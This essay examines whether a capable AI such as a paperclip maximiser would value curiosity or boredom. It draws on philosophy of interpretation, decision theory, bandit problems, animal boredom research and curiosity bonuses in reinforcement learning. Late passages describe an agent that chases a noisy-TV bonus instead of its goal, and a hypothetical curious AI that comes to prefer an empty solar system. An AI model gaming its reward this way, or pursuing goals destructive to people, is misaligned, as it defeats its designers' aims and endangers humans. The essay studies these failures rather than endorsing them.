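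The presumption can be overridden. Lewis's example is "quaddition", which works like addition for small numbers but gives the answer 5 whenever a number is too large. We normally take people to be adding, but someone could decide to quadd to tease philosophers, and then the odd interpretation would be correct. Lewis later remarked that a "bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible", as quoted in Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, but the limits on basic desires in that passage are also only presumptive. Elliott explains that they mainly break ties between interpretations that fit a creature's behaviour equally well.

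A paperclip maximiser produces such a tie. We could say that it wants paperclips and has sensible beliefs. Or we could say that it wants people to be happy, and believes that each paperclip brings joy to somebody in a region of space that nobody will ever observe. The second interpretation gives it a more reasonable desire but a much less reasonable belief, since it has no evidence that these people exist. Lewis gives no exact rule for weighing the reasonableness of desires against that of beliefs. But the only surprising thing in the first interpretation is the desire for paperclips, which isn't very surprising in something with the history of a paperclip machine. Both interpretations also predict the same behaviour, including turning cities into paperclips.

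### Looking inside the machine

With a machine, we could also look at how it works. In his postscripts to *Radical Interpretation* (1983), Lewis says that what a state means depends on what it normally does in creatures of the same kind. His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. If a certain hardware state means that a certain number is in register 17, it means this even in a defective 58C where the state has the wrong effects. Similarly, a company might make ten thousand household robots, all with a state that normally leads them to help people. In one defective robot, the same state leads it to make paperclips. On Lewis's view, that robot may still want to help, because of what the state does in the other robots, but its owner couldn't use their behavior to predict what it will do.

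In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) adapts radical interpretation to AI. Davidson's interpreter relied mainly on behaviour, but researchers can also use a neural network's structure, weights (the numbers that training adjusts), internal activity and history. Chalmers wants them to build a "thought logging" system that would list an AI's goals and judgements as they occur. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning and an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win.

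Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues that suggests how this could work. They trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a second program to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, such as whether a particular square held a black tile. When researchers changed the activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. They didn't need to assume that the network shared any of their values.

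But this result is about something like a belief. Chalmers says that such research has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge, and that nobody yet has broad and reliable techniques. He cites philosophers, including Goldstein and Levinstein, who have applied interpretationist theories to the question of whether language models have beliefs and desires. He also suggests avoiding that question by speaking of "goals", since even a thermostat plausibly has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. A follower of Anscombe who won't say that the maximiser wants paperclips can still agree that paperclips are its goal.

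Knowing how engineers trained a machine would not remove every doubt about its goal either. If they rewarded it until 2030 for making paperclips, its record up to then would fit the goal of making paperclips and the goal of making paperclips until 2040 and staples after that equally well. Examining its internal workings might show which goal it has. If it didn't, an interpreter would need Lewis's presumption in favour of natural contents. That presumption is a kind of charity, but it doesn't favour human ends, because "as many paperclips as possible" is a much simpler goal than most of the things people want.

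### What intelligible agents have to share

An interpretationist can answer that the paperclip maximiser was never wholly alien, because it wants objects we recognise, believes that steel exists, and counts the way we do. If its goal corresponded to nothing we could pick out and its beliefs to no world we recognised, we would have no reason to call it an agent rather than a complicated physical process like the weather. Davidson insists that this is "built into the concepts of belief, desire, and meaning" and doesn't just happen to be true of the minds we have met.

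This argument is plausible, though Chalmers allows that an AI might have thoughts that no human language can express, for which we would need new notation. But the argument rules out only things that we can't understand as pursuing any goal. Yudkowsky worries about machines that pursue a recognisable goal very well. To be understood, these machines must be fairly coherent and mostly right about obvious things. In a passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis asked only for a "modicum of rationality".

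That modicum includes some learning. If a machine's beliefs never changed when it started to rain, nobody could interpret any of its sentences as being about rain. But an agent can notice rain without investigating it, let alone enjoying the investigation. We easily understand people who lack curiosity about most things, such as a neighbour who has driven the same car for twenty years and never wondered what is under the bonnet. *Language and the Objectivity of Value*, a thesis that builds on Davidson, argues that all thinking creatures share certain basic values, including ethical ones. Even if they do, showing that curiosity is one of those values would take a separate argument.

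Anscombe's stricter test requires an agent to see some good in what it wants, but it doesn't require the agent to be curious or get bored, because there are many forms of good and no agent has to want all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake eater passes the test, since it is easy to say what is desirable about cheesecake, but it still stops experimenting once it has found the best recipe.

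## How much exploring the best policy contains

The cheesecake eater stops experimenting, while Tim Tyler expects capable agents to keep looking as long as they have a large space to search. Part of this disagreement is mathematical. Once we specify what an agent wants, what it believes and how its surroundings change, we can often work out the best policy and how much exploring it contains. The amount can range from none to a steady share of the agent's time forever.

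### Free information

The most general result, a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, implies that an ideal agent never expects to do worse by accepting free information before making a choice. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, finds the idea in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

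Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a machine that makes 10 clips a day, and is considering a new setting. With probability 0.3 the new setting would make 14 clips a day, and with probability 0.7 only 5. The average is 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.7, so if the agent had to choose without learning more, it would keep the old setting. Now suppose an engineer offers to tell it the true figure for free. It will switch if the answer is 14 and stay at 10 if the answer is 5, so before hearing the answer it expects to make 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.2 clips a day, which is 1.2 more than it would make without the engineer's help.

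By the theorem, the value of information, calculated as in the buried treasure example, is never negative. An informed agent can always take the same action whatever the answer, so the freedom to vary its action can't lower its expected utility. If one action is best whatever the answer, the information has no value. A paperclip maximiser therefore has no reason to learn the date of the Battle of Hastings, even if doing so takes no resources, unless the date might affect what it does.

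Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to agents that become more confident of something without becoming certain. But the theorem has several conditions. The information must be free, and Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now* that this means getting it takes no time and forgoes no opportunities, as well as costing no money. Getting the information must not change the facts that matter. In Skyrms's example, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will respond sensibly to what it learns, unlike Skyrms's compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst action. Finally, learning something can make an option less valuable. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes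 a reader who would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but only while she doesn't know who the villain is.

Other exceptions are harder to dismiss as hidden costs. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with no markings and a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance tells you the direction only to within one place on either side, so if the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so you now think the number is probably even, and you are wrong. If the number is even, a glance will likewise suggest that it is odd. Suppose you can buy a bet on "odd" or "even" for 60 cents, and a winning bet pays a dollar. Without looking, you would sensibly buy neither, but after looking you would buy the one that is certain to lose. The example depends on the disputed view that you can receive evidence from perception without knowing exactly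 what that evidence is.

People who dislike risk in certain ways may also have reason to refuse free information. Suppose a lottery has 100 numbers. Many people would rather win $5 million if the number is between 2 and 11 than $1 million if it is between 1 and 11. But if both options also pay $1 million for any number from 12 to 100, the second option guarantees $1 million, and many people switch to it. If they learn that the number is 11 or lower, the two decisions become identical, so they will presumably choose the same way in both. In one of them, they will then be willing to choose the option they first rejected. Standard decision theory forbids these preferences, but Ahmed and Salow point out that several rival theories allow them. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2022) discusses a similar problem for agents whose beliefs don't have exact probabilities, and favours theories that permit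 them to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to avoid it.

The theorem can also fail for an agent that judges an action by what the action would be evidence of. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a visible $1,000. Someone who is good at predicting your choices has put $1 million in the box only if she expected you to leave the $1,000 behind. This agent takes only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. According to Skyrms, it would refuse a free look inside the box before choosing. After looking, it would take the $1,000 too, whatever it saw, and that would be evidence that the predictor had left the box empty.

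Few of these exceptions matter to a paperclip maximiser choosing a machine setting. Ahmed and Salow's replacement for Good's theorem is more relevant. They argue that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely, and that learning the answer is only one way to do this. For example, you could program a computer to bet according to what a coin is made of, and never find out yourself. A paperclip maximiser could similarly fit its machine with a valve that responds to the humidity, without ever knowing how humid it was. So an agent may not need knowledge, or a love of acquiring it, to get the benefit.

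### Paying for a trial

Usually there is no helpful engineer, so the maximiser has to run the new setting for a day to find out how good it is. It expects to make 7.7 clips that day instead of 10, and 11.2 on each later day. With two days left, the trial isn't worthwhile, because 7.7 + 11.2 = 18.9 is less than 20. With three days left it is barely worthwhile, because 7.7 + 2 × 11.2 = 30.1 is more than 30. With a thousand days left, the agent expects about 11,197 clips if it runs the trial and 10,000 if it doesn't. Even then it needs only one trial, so it explores for one day and repeats itself for the other 999.

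The agent might have other ideas to test, but each success raises the output that the next idea has to beat. If the first trial reveals a setting that makes 14 clips, testing a second idea with the same prospects would gain nothing, because it can do no better than 14.

Yudkowsky also mentions in *In Praise of Boredom* that an agent might not explore by trial at all if it could find the answer by "more abstract and efficient thinking". With a good simulation of the machine, the engineer could test the new setting for the price of some electricity, so checking it would be worthwhile even on the last day. An observer would see only a machine that ran the same way every day, or changed once. A better searcher may therefore vary its behaviour less than a worse one.

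All this assumes that the new setting's yield stays the same. Suppose instead that the yield is redrawn at random every 30 days, on a known date, with the same probabilities as before. The agent should then run a trial on the first day of each period, for as long as the periods continue. It loses 2.3 clips that day and expects to gain 29 × 1.2 = 34.8 over the rest of the period, a net gain of 32.5.

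Faster change doesn't always justify more exploring. If the yield changes every three days, a trial in each period gains only 0.1 clips. If it changes every two days, a trial loses 1.1 clips, so the best policy is never to run one. The result would be out of date before the agent could make enough use of it.

### Giving up on a good option

A single day rarely shows how good a method is. Statisticians call the problem of choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs a "multi-armed bandit," after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In one important version of the problem, the best policy is to calculate a number for each option, the Gittins index, from that option's own record, and choose the option with the highest number. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning*, applies this rule to job search and the choice of an occupation.

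The index is the guaranteed payment per round that would be as attractive as trying the option, given that the agent can stop at any time. *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) divides it into the reward the agent expects immediately and an extra amount for what it may learn. The rule assumes that a reward loses a fixed proportion of its value with each round of delay, and that options don't change while the agent isn't trying them.

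Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails. The second option is equally likely to be good, with a 0.8 chance of success in every round, or bad, with a 0.2 chance. A reward in the next round is worth 0.9 times as much as the same reward now.

| Record of the uncertain option | Chance that it is good | Expected reward next round | Gittins index |
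|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet tried | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One failure | 1/5 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Two failures | 1/17 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

After one failure, the agent expects only 0.32 from another try, but it tries again because the index is still above 0.5. It gives up after a second failure.

We can check this decision without the index. Let p be the chance that the option is good. Another try gives up 0.5 − (0.2 + 0.6p) = 0.3 − 0.6p on average. Suppose, generously, that the try would reveal for certain whether the option is good. If it is, the agent gains 0.3 in every later round, which is worth 2.7 now. The try is then worthwhile only if 2.7p > 0.3 − 0.6p, which means p must be above 1/11. After two failures p is only 1/17, so the try is not worthwhile, and a real try would be worth even less because it would reveal less.

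The agent now takes the sure option for ever, because doing so teaches it nothing about the other one. A good option will fail in both of the first two rounds with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The agent also gives up if failures outnumber successes by two at any later point, so its total chance of abandoning a good option is 1/16. This isn't a flaw in the policy, because the agent expects a total worth about 6.02 at the outset, compared with 5 if it never tried the uncertain option. An agent that knew the truth from the start would expect 6.5, but an agent that has to explore can't match that, because exploring sacrifices some reward.

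In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), the economist Michael Rothschild considered a seller who chooses from a limited set of prices without knowing how customers will respond. He found that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never find out which price is best, which economists call incomplete learning. Easley and Kiefer studied a more general problem in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988) and found that the agent's beliefs eventually settle, but not always on the truth. Learning everything is the best policy only in some cases.

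Patience reduces the danger of incomplete learning. If a reward in the next round is worth 0.99 of the same reward now, the threshold in the example falls from 1/11 to 1/101. Two failures at the start no longer stop the agent from trying again, but four do. A good option fails its first four tries with probability 0.0016.

The upper confidence bound rule adds a bonus for options the agent has rarely tried. The bonus keeps growing while the agent neglects an option, so the agent never abandons any option permanently. But the bonus grows very slowly. If the uncertain option is bad, the agent will try it roughly 80 times in the first thousand rounds and roughly 300 times in the first million, by which point it spends nearly all its time on the sure option.

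### Exploring enough to be certain

Some researchers have designed agents that accept no risk of settling on the wrong option. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one called Inq, which becomes "distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness." The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to set out. This exploring makes Inq "asymptotically optimal", which means that in any world a computer could in principle simulate, its performance will eventually approach the best possible from whatever situation it is then in.

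Inq gives less support than it might seem to the view that a fully capable agent has to be curious, because exploring as much as Inq does is dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that as long as such an agent can still do things that might destroy it, it will eventually do one of them and be destroyed. It can avoid this only by losing the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues count that as incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power to act.

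The proof relies on worlds that are exactly like the real one until the agent has done a certain thing, say, ten times, and then give it the highest possible reward forever. Nine attempts without that reward can't rule out such a world, and an agent that has to do well in every computable world can't ignore it. It therefore makes a tenth attempt, and by the same reasoning an eleventh, and keeps trying everything again for as long as it has the opportunity. If one of these things has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand attempts and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving ten thousand.

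The general theorem assumes that the real world offers no way to get nearly perfect rewards forever, though Cohen and colleagues say existing agents of this kind, including Inq, are doomed even without that assumption. The guarantee of eventual success is also less valuable than it sounds, because an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if it does as well as any agent could there.

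One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. Most of us would say he was right not to try, and an agent that only maximises its expected reward would not jump either if it thought the chance of flying was low enough.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of such an agent deciding to stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives nothing until some unknown date, and 1 in every round after that. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the date never coming, and spreads the rest over all possible dates, with earlier ones more likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once, in the first round, is worthwhile because it has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the first action. But if the agent tries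 it in round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another try then has a value of at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops exploring for good.

"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" also presents a safer agent, Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. Mentee is curious in the sense that it is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot, but the chance that it does so falls towards zero. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor.

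The theorem about destruction refutes the idea that a more rational agent would always explore more. In a dangerous world, an agent that wants to go on making paperclips has good reason to leave some questions unanswered. But the theorem concerns an unlimited future, so it doesn't show that any particular agent will be destroyed soon. It also doesn't apply to agents that rule out some computable worlds from the beginning.

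### Whether a search can run out

A universe contains more to discover than a machine with two settings does. In an online exchange about *Value is Fragile*, a mathematician argued that a paperclip maximiser might never run out of interesting things to do. The mathematician's first example was the Lévy flight, a search pattern of many short moves and occasional very long ones. The mathematician said that fruit flies and the coast guard both search this way because it is mathematically optimal, and concluded that human boredom approximates the best way of exploring, so a superintelligence would have "better boredom".

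Lévy flights can be efficient when a searcher has no map and its targets are scarce and unpredictably located. A coast guard that knows the currents can do better by working out where a missing boat has probably drifted. Even where a Lévy flight is the best pattern, a simple device with a list of random numbers can follow it, and there is no reason for it to continue once it has found the boat. So the example supports Tyler's claim that good searchers move on, but it doesn't show that they never stop searching.

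The mathematician also argued that some problems are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can solve every case. If any of these problems mattered to filling the universe with paperclips, the maximiser would never run out of interesting mathematics to do. Another participant replied that a problem can exist without being worth solving. If the maximiser couldn't tell whether a program would ever finish running, it could use a different one.

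There is also a general reason to expect useful discoveries to run out, even if interesting ones don't. If the available matter can make only a limited number of paperclips, the total improvement is limited too. A method that already achieves half the maximum can improve by 1 per cent at most 69 times. Any further improvements must be smaller, and eventually they will be too small to justify the thinking needed to find them. The maximiser would then have no reason to do more mathematics, even if the mathematics were still beautiful.

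The second participant drew a similar lesson from games. Beginners know few coherent strategies and good players know many, but the variety shrinks again as play approaches perfection. Chess players love tactics and strategy, but the perfect moves listed in endgame databases are often baffling, with no justification except that they win. The mathematician answered that some perfect play is fun to watch, such as speedruns, in which players or software finish a video game as quickly as possible. But speedruns can also be dull. The fastest run of *Elden Ring*, a game designed to challenge experts for hours, took under seven minutes and consisted largely of running through doors and twitching on the spot. The second participant said that working out such a route may be fascinating, but only once, and everything after that is repetition.

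However, these games have fixed rules, and nobody in a chess ending can invent a new piece. The participant who used them as evidence also observed that the makers of ordinary games have to keep changing the rules to stop players from settling on one dull strategy. The mathematician thought that a paperclip maximiser would have to stay intelligent if it shared the universe with many other intelligent beings. The other replied that thinking uses a lot of resources, and that when resources are tightly limited, the winners tend to be simple and fast, like viruses and beetles. Both had only analogies for the far future. The argument about diminishing improvements is stronger than those analogies, provided that the world stays much the same.

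### Stable worlds and changing ones

Yudkowsky is therefore largely right about the best policy in a stable world. The agent does most of its exploring early, then always or almost always repeats the same choice, which may even be the wrong one. Tyler is right about worlds that keep changing, including those changed by competition, although the amount of exploring depends on the kind of change.

Suppose that each morning there is a 1 in 30 chance that the new machine setting's yield is redrawn without warning, with the same odds as before. While the new setting makes 14 clips, the agent keeps using it and notices at once if the yield drops. But when the agent goes back to the old setting, it can't see whether the new one has improved, so the reason to try it again gets stronger with time, as it did in Agrawal and colleagues' simulation. If the agent cares about its average output over a very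 long time, the best plan is to use the old setting for 17 days and try the new one again on the eighteenth. This averages about 10.77 clips a day, compared with 10 if the agent never explores and about 11.08 if it knows when the changes happen. *Restless Bandits and Competition* makes the general point that an agent should never entirely give up on a poor option if it may have become a better one.

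An onlooker would think this agent was content for two and a half weeks and then restless. An agent keeps exploring forever only if it expects useful changes to keep coming and to last long enough to be worth finding. The mere possibility of change isn't enough. In Cohen and colleagues' example, the second action could also improve without warning, but the agent gave up on it because each round without an improvement made a later one less likely.

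For the paperclip maximiser, the eighteenth day is only the day when a trial becomes worthwhile. Suppose a second agent also likes novelty, and values a change of setting as much as 2 extra clips. The two will behave alike on many days, so an observer may have trouble telling them apart. They can differ when a trial is expected to lose clips. With two days left and an untested setting that will not change, a trial loses 1.1 clips on average. The first agent keeps the old setting, but the second still runs the trial. The Princeton students who gave up points to leave a game with visible answers seem to have behaved more like the second agent.

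## Whether a useful habit becomes an end in itself

The Princeton students may have kept exploring out of habit after it stopped being useful. John Stuart Mill thought that people often turn means into ends like this. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he observed that people first want money for what it buys, but some come to want to own it more than to spend it. Similarly, a prospector might start digging test holes to find gold and later dig them because he likes to see what is down there. If nearly every capable learner changed in this way, most capable agents would value discovery for its own sake, even though this doesn't follow from discovery being useful.

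One test is whether an agent still explores when it gains nothing else from exploring. But an agent that passes may not want knowledge as such. Hunger evolved because bodies need nutrients, yet a hungry dog just wants to eat the sausage. Similarly, a curious dog may want to sniff a bag without wanting knowledge.

### People who are happy with the same again

Hanson told Yudkowsky that he was describing "the Eliezer concept of boring", and other readers of *In Praise of Boredom* took up the point. One contrasted people who can play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have the newest game in Final Fantasy, a series of long adventures. The same reader added that bowling is much simpler than handball, and plenty of people don't find it boring. A powerful AI sharing out the resources of the future would be wasting them if it gave bowlers ever more complicated games.

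Another reader defended Yudkowsky, arguing that the lives of Hanson's contented winners probably change more from year to year than they seem to, and that these people couldn't bear a life as static as one level of a video game. The reader admitted that many people don't act from day to day as if they valued novelty in Yudkowsky's sense, and suggested that it might be an ideal they apply only when they think about their lives from a distance.

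A third suggestion is that interest recovers over time. Strawberries every six months may never be as good as the first time, but they don't obviously keep getting worse. This would count against Yudkowsky's view that people want a steady supply of new things to learn. Someone with 180 favourite treats could have one a day and go about six months before repeating any of them. She might not mind that nothing new happened to her after the first six months.

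Psychologists have measured how much people differ in how easily they get bored. Farmer and Sundberg published the Boredom Proneness Scale in 1986. It has 28 items, including one about whether other people's home movies or travel slides bore you tremendously. When people retook the test a week later, their two scores correlated at 0.83, so the differences between people are fairly stable, at least over a week. Nobody seems to know how far these differences are inborn. *The meaning of boredom* (2024) lists the influence of genes on boredom among the unanswered research questions.

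Chin and colleagues, in *Bored in the USA* (2017), analysed more than a million reports from 3,867 American adults, who recorded their activities and feelings every half hour while awake. People mentioned boredom in 2.8 per cent of the reports, and about 37 per cent of them never mentioned it during a period of up to ten days. This may be weaker evidence for Hanson than it looks, because a person who is never bored may be good at changing activities in time, just as someone who eats regular meals may never report hunger.

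Experiments that control how much variety people get avoid this problem. *Rat boredom-like behaviour in a monotonous versus a varied foraging task* (Burn, Ng and Parker, 2025) reviews several. In one, people who ate the same sauce once a week for ten weeks became more bored with it than people who rotated among three sauces. In another, students set their phones to greyscale for eight to ten days. They used the phones less, but only 23 per cent called the grey screen boring. In a third, people rated a monotonous task and a varied one as about equally boring, though they preferred the varied one. So people can want variety without being more bored when they don't get it.

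Some people will even choose something unpleasant over nothing. For *Just Think* (2014), Wilson and colleagues left people alone in a room for 15 minutes with a button that gave them an electric shock. All of them had tried the shock beforehand and said they would pay to avoid it, but 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once. They earned nothing and already knew what the shock felt like, which suggests a drive for stimulation even when it brings no further benefit. The other 24 people never pressed the button, so the drive is weak in many people, or they have other ways of satisfying it.

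Like the students who left easy games, the people who pressed the button may have wanted relief from tedium rather than stimulation for its own sake. The psychologist Jordan Litman makes a similar distinction in questionnaires on curiosity, between enjoying the exploration of new ideas and feeling unable to rest until you know an answer. People who score high on one tend to score high on the other, but the scores differ often enough for him to measure them separately. Discovery is most clearly an end in itself for people who enjoy it, though even they may disagree about how much of it a good life needs.

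### Animals that get bored

The commenter who argued that competition would preserve boredom also claimed that parrots, dogs, cats and humans get bored, while spiders, sea urchins, molluscs, most fish and perhaps alligators don't. The species that get bored have to learn, and they tend to have large brains, long lives and few offspring. The others can rely on inherited behaviour. If this is right, anything that has to learn a great deal over a long life may well become prone to boredom, whatever its ancestry.

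The commenter identified most of the animals that don't get bored by the fact that they hardly move. This is a poor test, because an animal may lie still when it is bored. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, found a better one. They reasoned that an understimulated animal should take more interest in everything, including things it dislikes, whereas an apathetic or depressed animal should take less interest, at least in pleasant things. They predicted:

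| State | Interest in unpleasant things | Interest in neutral things | Interest in pleasant things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apathy | Low | Low | Low |
| Loss of pleasure | Normal | Low | Low |
| Boredom | High | High | High |

For about seven months, 16 mink lived in bare wire cages. Another 13 had the same kind of cage with a tunnel to a larger one, which had running water, shelves and rubber dog toys, and received a new object every month. Meagher and Mason then presented the mink with ten stimuli, usually for five minutes each. Some were unpleasant, such as puffs of air and a glove that the mink associated with handling; some were neutral, such as a scented candle and a plastic bottle; and some were pleasant, such as a moving toothbrush, which mink love to chase.

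The mink from the bare cages touched all three kinds of stimulus sooner. They also spent more time facing and touching them, although when Meagher and Mason analysed each kind separately, the difference was statistically significant only for the neutral ones. They showed neither more nor less fear than the other mink. They ate more treats, but that difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. These results fit boredom and count against apathy. They would also fit an animal that was only comparing its options, since a mink with a pool nearby has less reason to investigate a candle. Meagher and Mason tested each mink only when it was in its home cage, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

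Mink that spent more time lying still with their eyes open tended to show more interest in some of the stimuli. The correlation is tentative, and it also failed the correction for multiple tests. If it holds up, some of the motionless animals on the commenter's list could be bored.

Mink also fit the commenter's theory badly, because they are small and usually live only a few years in the wild. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025), a European scientific opinion on fur farming, offers another explanation of why bare cages don't suit them. Wild mink spend much of their waking time hunting and defending territory, so they are adapted to daily bursts of intense stimulation followed by long rests.

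Rats have even shorter lives. *Bored at home?* (2022), a review of work on laboratory rodents, speculates that their boredom is real and that researchers underestimate it, partly because mice gnaw the bars and turn backflips less often in more stimulating cages. The experiment by Burn and colleagues gives this idea only slight support. They had 20 rats dig for food in ten two-minute trials. The flavour, the digging material and the objects marking the food stayed the same throughout one version of the task and changed on every trial in the other. Each rat did both versions, 10 to 20 days apart.

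Towards the end of the monotonous version, the rats touched a box that they associated with going home about 3.4 times a minute, compared with 2.3 in the varied version. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 0.009, which is too high to pass a strict correction for the number of tests. Burn and colleagues analysed more than a dozen measures and found no other significant effect of variety. Three rats jumped out of the arena before the session ended, all during the varied version. Burn and colleagues suggest that the rats may have been too stressed to be bored, or that even the dull task was exciting after a laboratory cage.

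The best support for the commenter comes from parrots. *Nature calls* (2021) compared pet parrots of 50 species and found that those with larger brains for their size were more prone to some kinds of repetitive behaviour in captivity. Relative brain size accounted for over 25 per cent of the differences between species in habits such as biting the cage bars, and nearly 20 per cent for whole-body habits such as repeatedly tracing the same route. Blue-and-yellow macaws, whose forebrains have more neurons than those of rhesus monkeys, were among the worst affected. But repetitive behaviour is an uncertain sign of boredom. Among the mink, those that paced most tended to show less interest in some of the stimuli, and Meagher and Mason wonder whether pacing itself provides some stimulation.

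Brain size therefore has some support, while a long life looks unnecessary. The evidence is thin, because few researchers have studied animal boredom experimentally. *Pet Owner Perception of Ferret Boredom* (2022) reports that such experiments had until then concentrated on mink and ferrets, which belong to the same family. Rats, mink and people may also have inherited boredom from a common ancestor rather than evolving it separately. Parrots are more distant relatives, but they still share much of their ancestry with us.

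Some animals seem to want information they can't use. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Preference for Advance Information about Upcoming Rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let thirsty monkeys choose whether to learn early how much water they were about to get. The monkeys came to prefer finding out, although this didn't change the amount. In later work by other researchers, monkeys gave up some of their water to find out early. A monkey that only calculated the value of information would not do this, since the information couldn't improve any later choice. But the monkeys might dislike suspense without valuing knowledge, as a person might pay to get a test result a day sooner.

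### A reward for surprise

Engineers have built something like curiosity into machines that learn by trial and error. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak and colleagues did it roughly as follows:

1. The agent takes in the present scene and chooses an action.
2. A separate network predicts what the agent will observe next.
3. The program compares the prediction with what happens.
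4. It gives the agent a bonus that grows with the size of the error.
5. It adjusts the agent to choose actions that bring more reward, and adjusts the predictor to make smaller errors.

The agent's total reward at each step is:

reward = points from the task + β × (size of the prediction error)²

Here β sets how much the bonus counts. The predictor predicts a new room poorly, so the agent gets a bonus for going in. As the predictor learns, the bonus for that room shrinks, and the agent has a reason to leave. If the bonus is 0.8 on the first visit and halves with each later visit, it is only 0.1 on the fourth. The same rule thus makes the agent seem curious at first and bored later.

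Designers add the bonus mainly because many tasks offer no reward for a long time. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb down ladders, avoid a rolling skull and reach a key before scoring anything. An agent that moves at random almost never gets that far, so it has almost no reward to learn from. DeepMind's 2015 game-playing program matched people at many Atari games but scored 0 at this one. Burda and colleagues used a different surprise bonus in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) and averaged over 8,000 points, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player.

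In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and other colleagues removed the points altogether and trained agents on surprise alone in 54 environments. One agent got through more than ten levels of *Super Mario Bros.* It wasn't directly rewarded for staying alive, but dying sent it back to the start, where it could already predict too much to be surprised. In *Pong*, the agents learned to keep the ball in play instead of winning the point.

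In the same study, Burda and colleagues demonstrated a weakness known as the noisy TV problem. They put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel to a random picture. The agent could never learn to predict the next picture, so the bonus never ran out, and the agent took much longer to learn to reach the goal. Pathak's method makes the predictor ignore anything the agent can't affect, such as leaves blowing in the background, but that didn't help here because the agent's own action changed the picture.

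Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.5 each time it changes the television channel. The exit is 30 steps away along a familiar corridor worth 0.1 a step, and reaching it brings 10 points and ends the game. Walking to the exit brings 30 × 0.1 + 10 = 13, while spending the same 30 steps changing channels brings 30 × 0.5 = 15, so the agent earns more reward by staying at the television. Its designers added the bonus to help it find the exit, but training rewards the agent for collecting the bonus whether or not doing so leads there.

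Rewarding an agent for improvement in its predictions, instead of for error, would remove the attraction of random pictures. They would soon stop earning it any reward, because nobody can get better at predicting them. The Princeton students' boredom followed roughly this pattern. *Merits of Curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, uses simulations to compare several possible rewards, including novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment, which is roughly how much the agent can affect what happens. Designers who agree to build a curious machine therefore still have to decide what it will be curious about.

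Developers who train an AI to be curious might not get the kind of curiosity they intended. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* imagines that xAI rewards an AI for every curious-seeming act, until it uncovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. But the AI might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, weighted by how interesting humans find it. Once it was powerful enough, it might prefer an empty solar system, because that is easy to know completely.

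### Whether a learner needs the drive

The writer Gwern Branwen wrote the long comment about kittens and robot cats under *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, and also published it on his own site as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. He argues that a learning system acquires abilities such as curiosity only when they help it earn reward, so it won't learn to explore if it can solve its problems without exploring. He remarks that plants are never curious and that grazing animals are not very curious.

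An artificial learner can escape many of the conditions that make curiosity useful to an animal. Like Branwen's robots, it can copy skills and pool experience. It can also practise in simulation and learn from recordings, including many years of video of people attempting stunts, so humans do some of its exploring for it. When many machines share what they learn, even the crude method of occasionally acting at random works surprisingly well.

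Branwen also describes a learner that would be hard to distinguish from a curious one, although it places no value on information for its own sake. If engineers train an agent in thousands of slightly different simulated worlds and reward it only for finishing its task, it will learn to try things out when it enters a new world, because that helps it finish. It would ignore a noisy television unless the television had something to do with the task.

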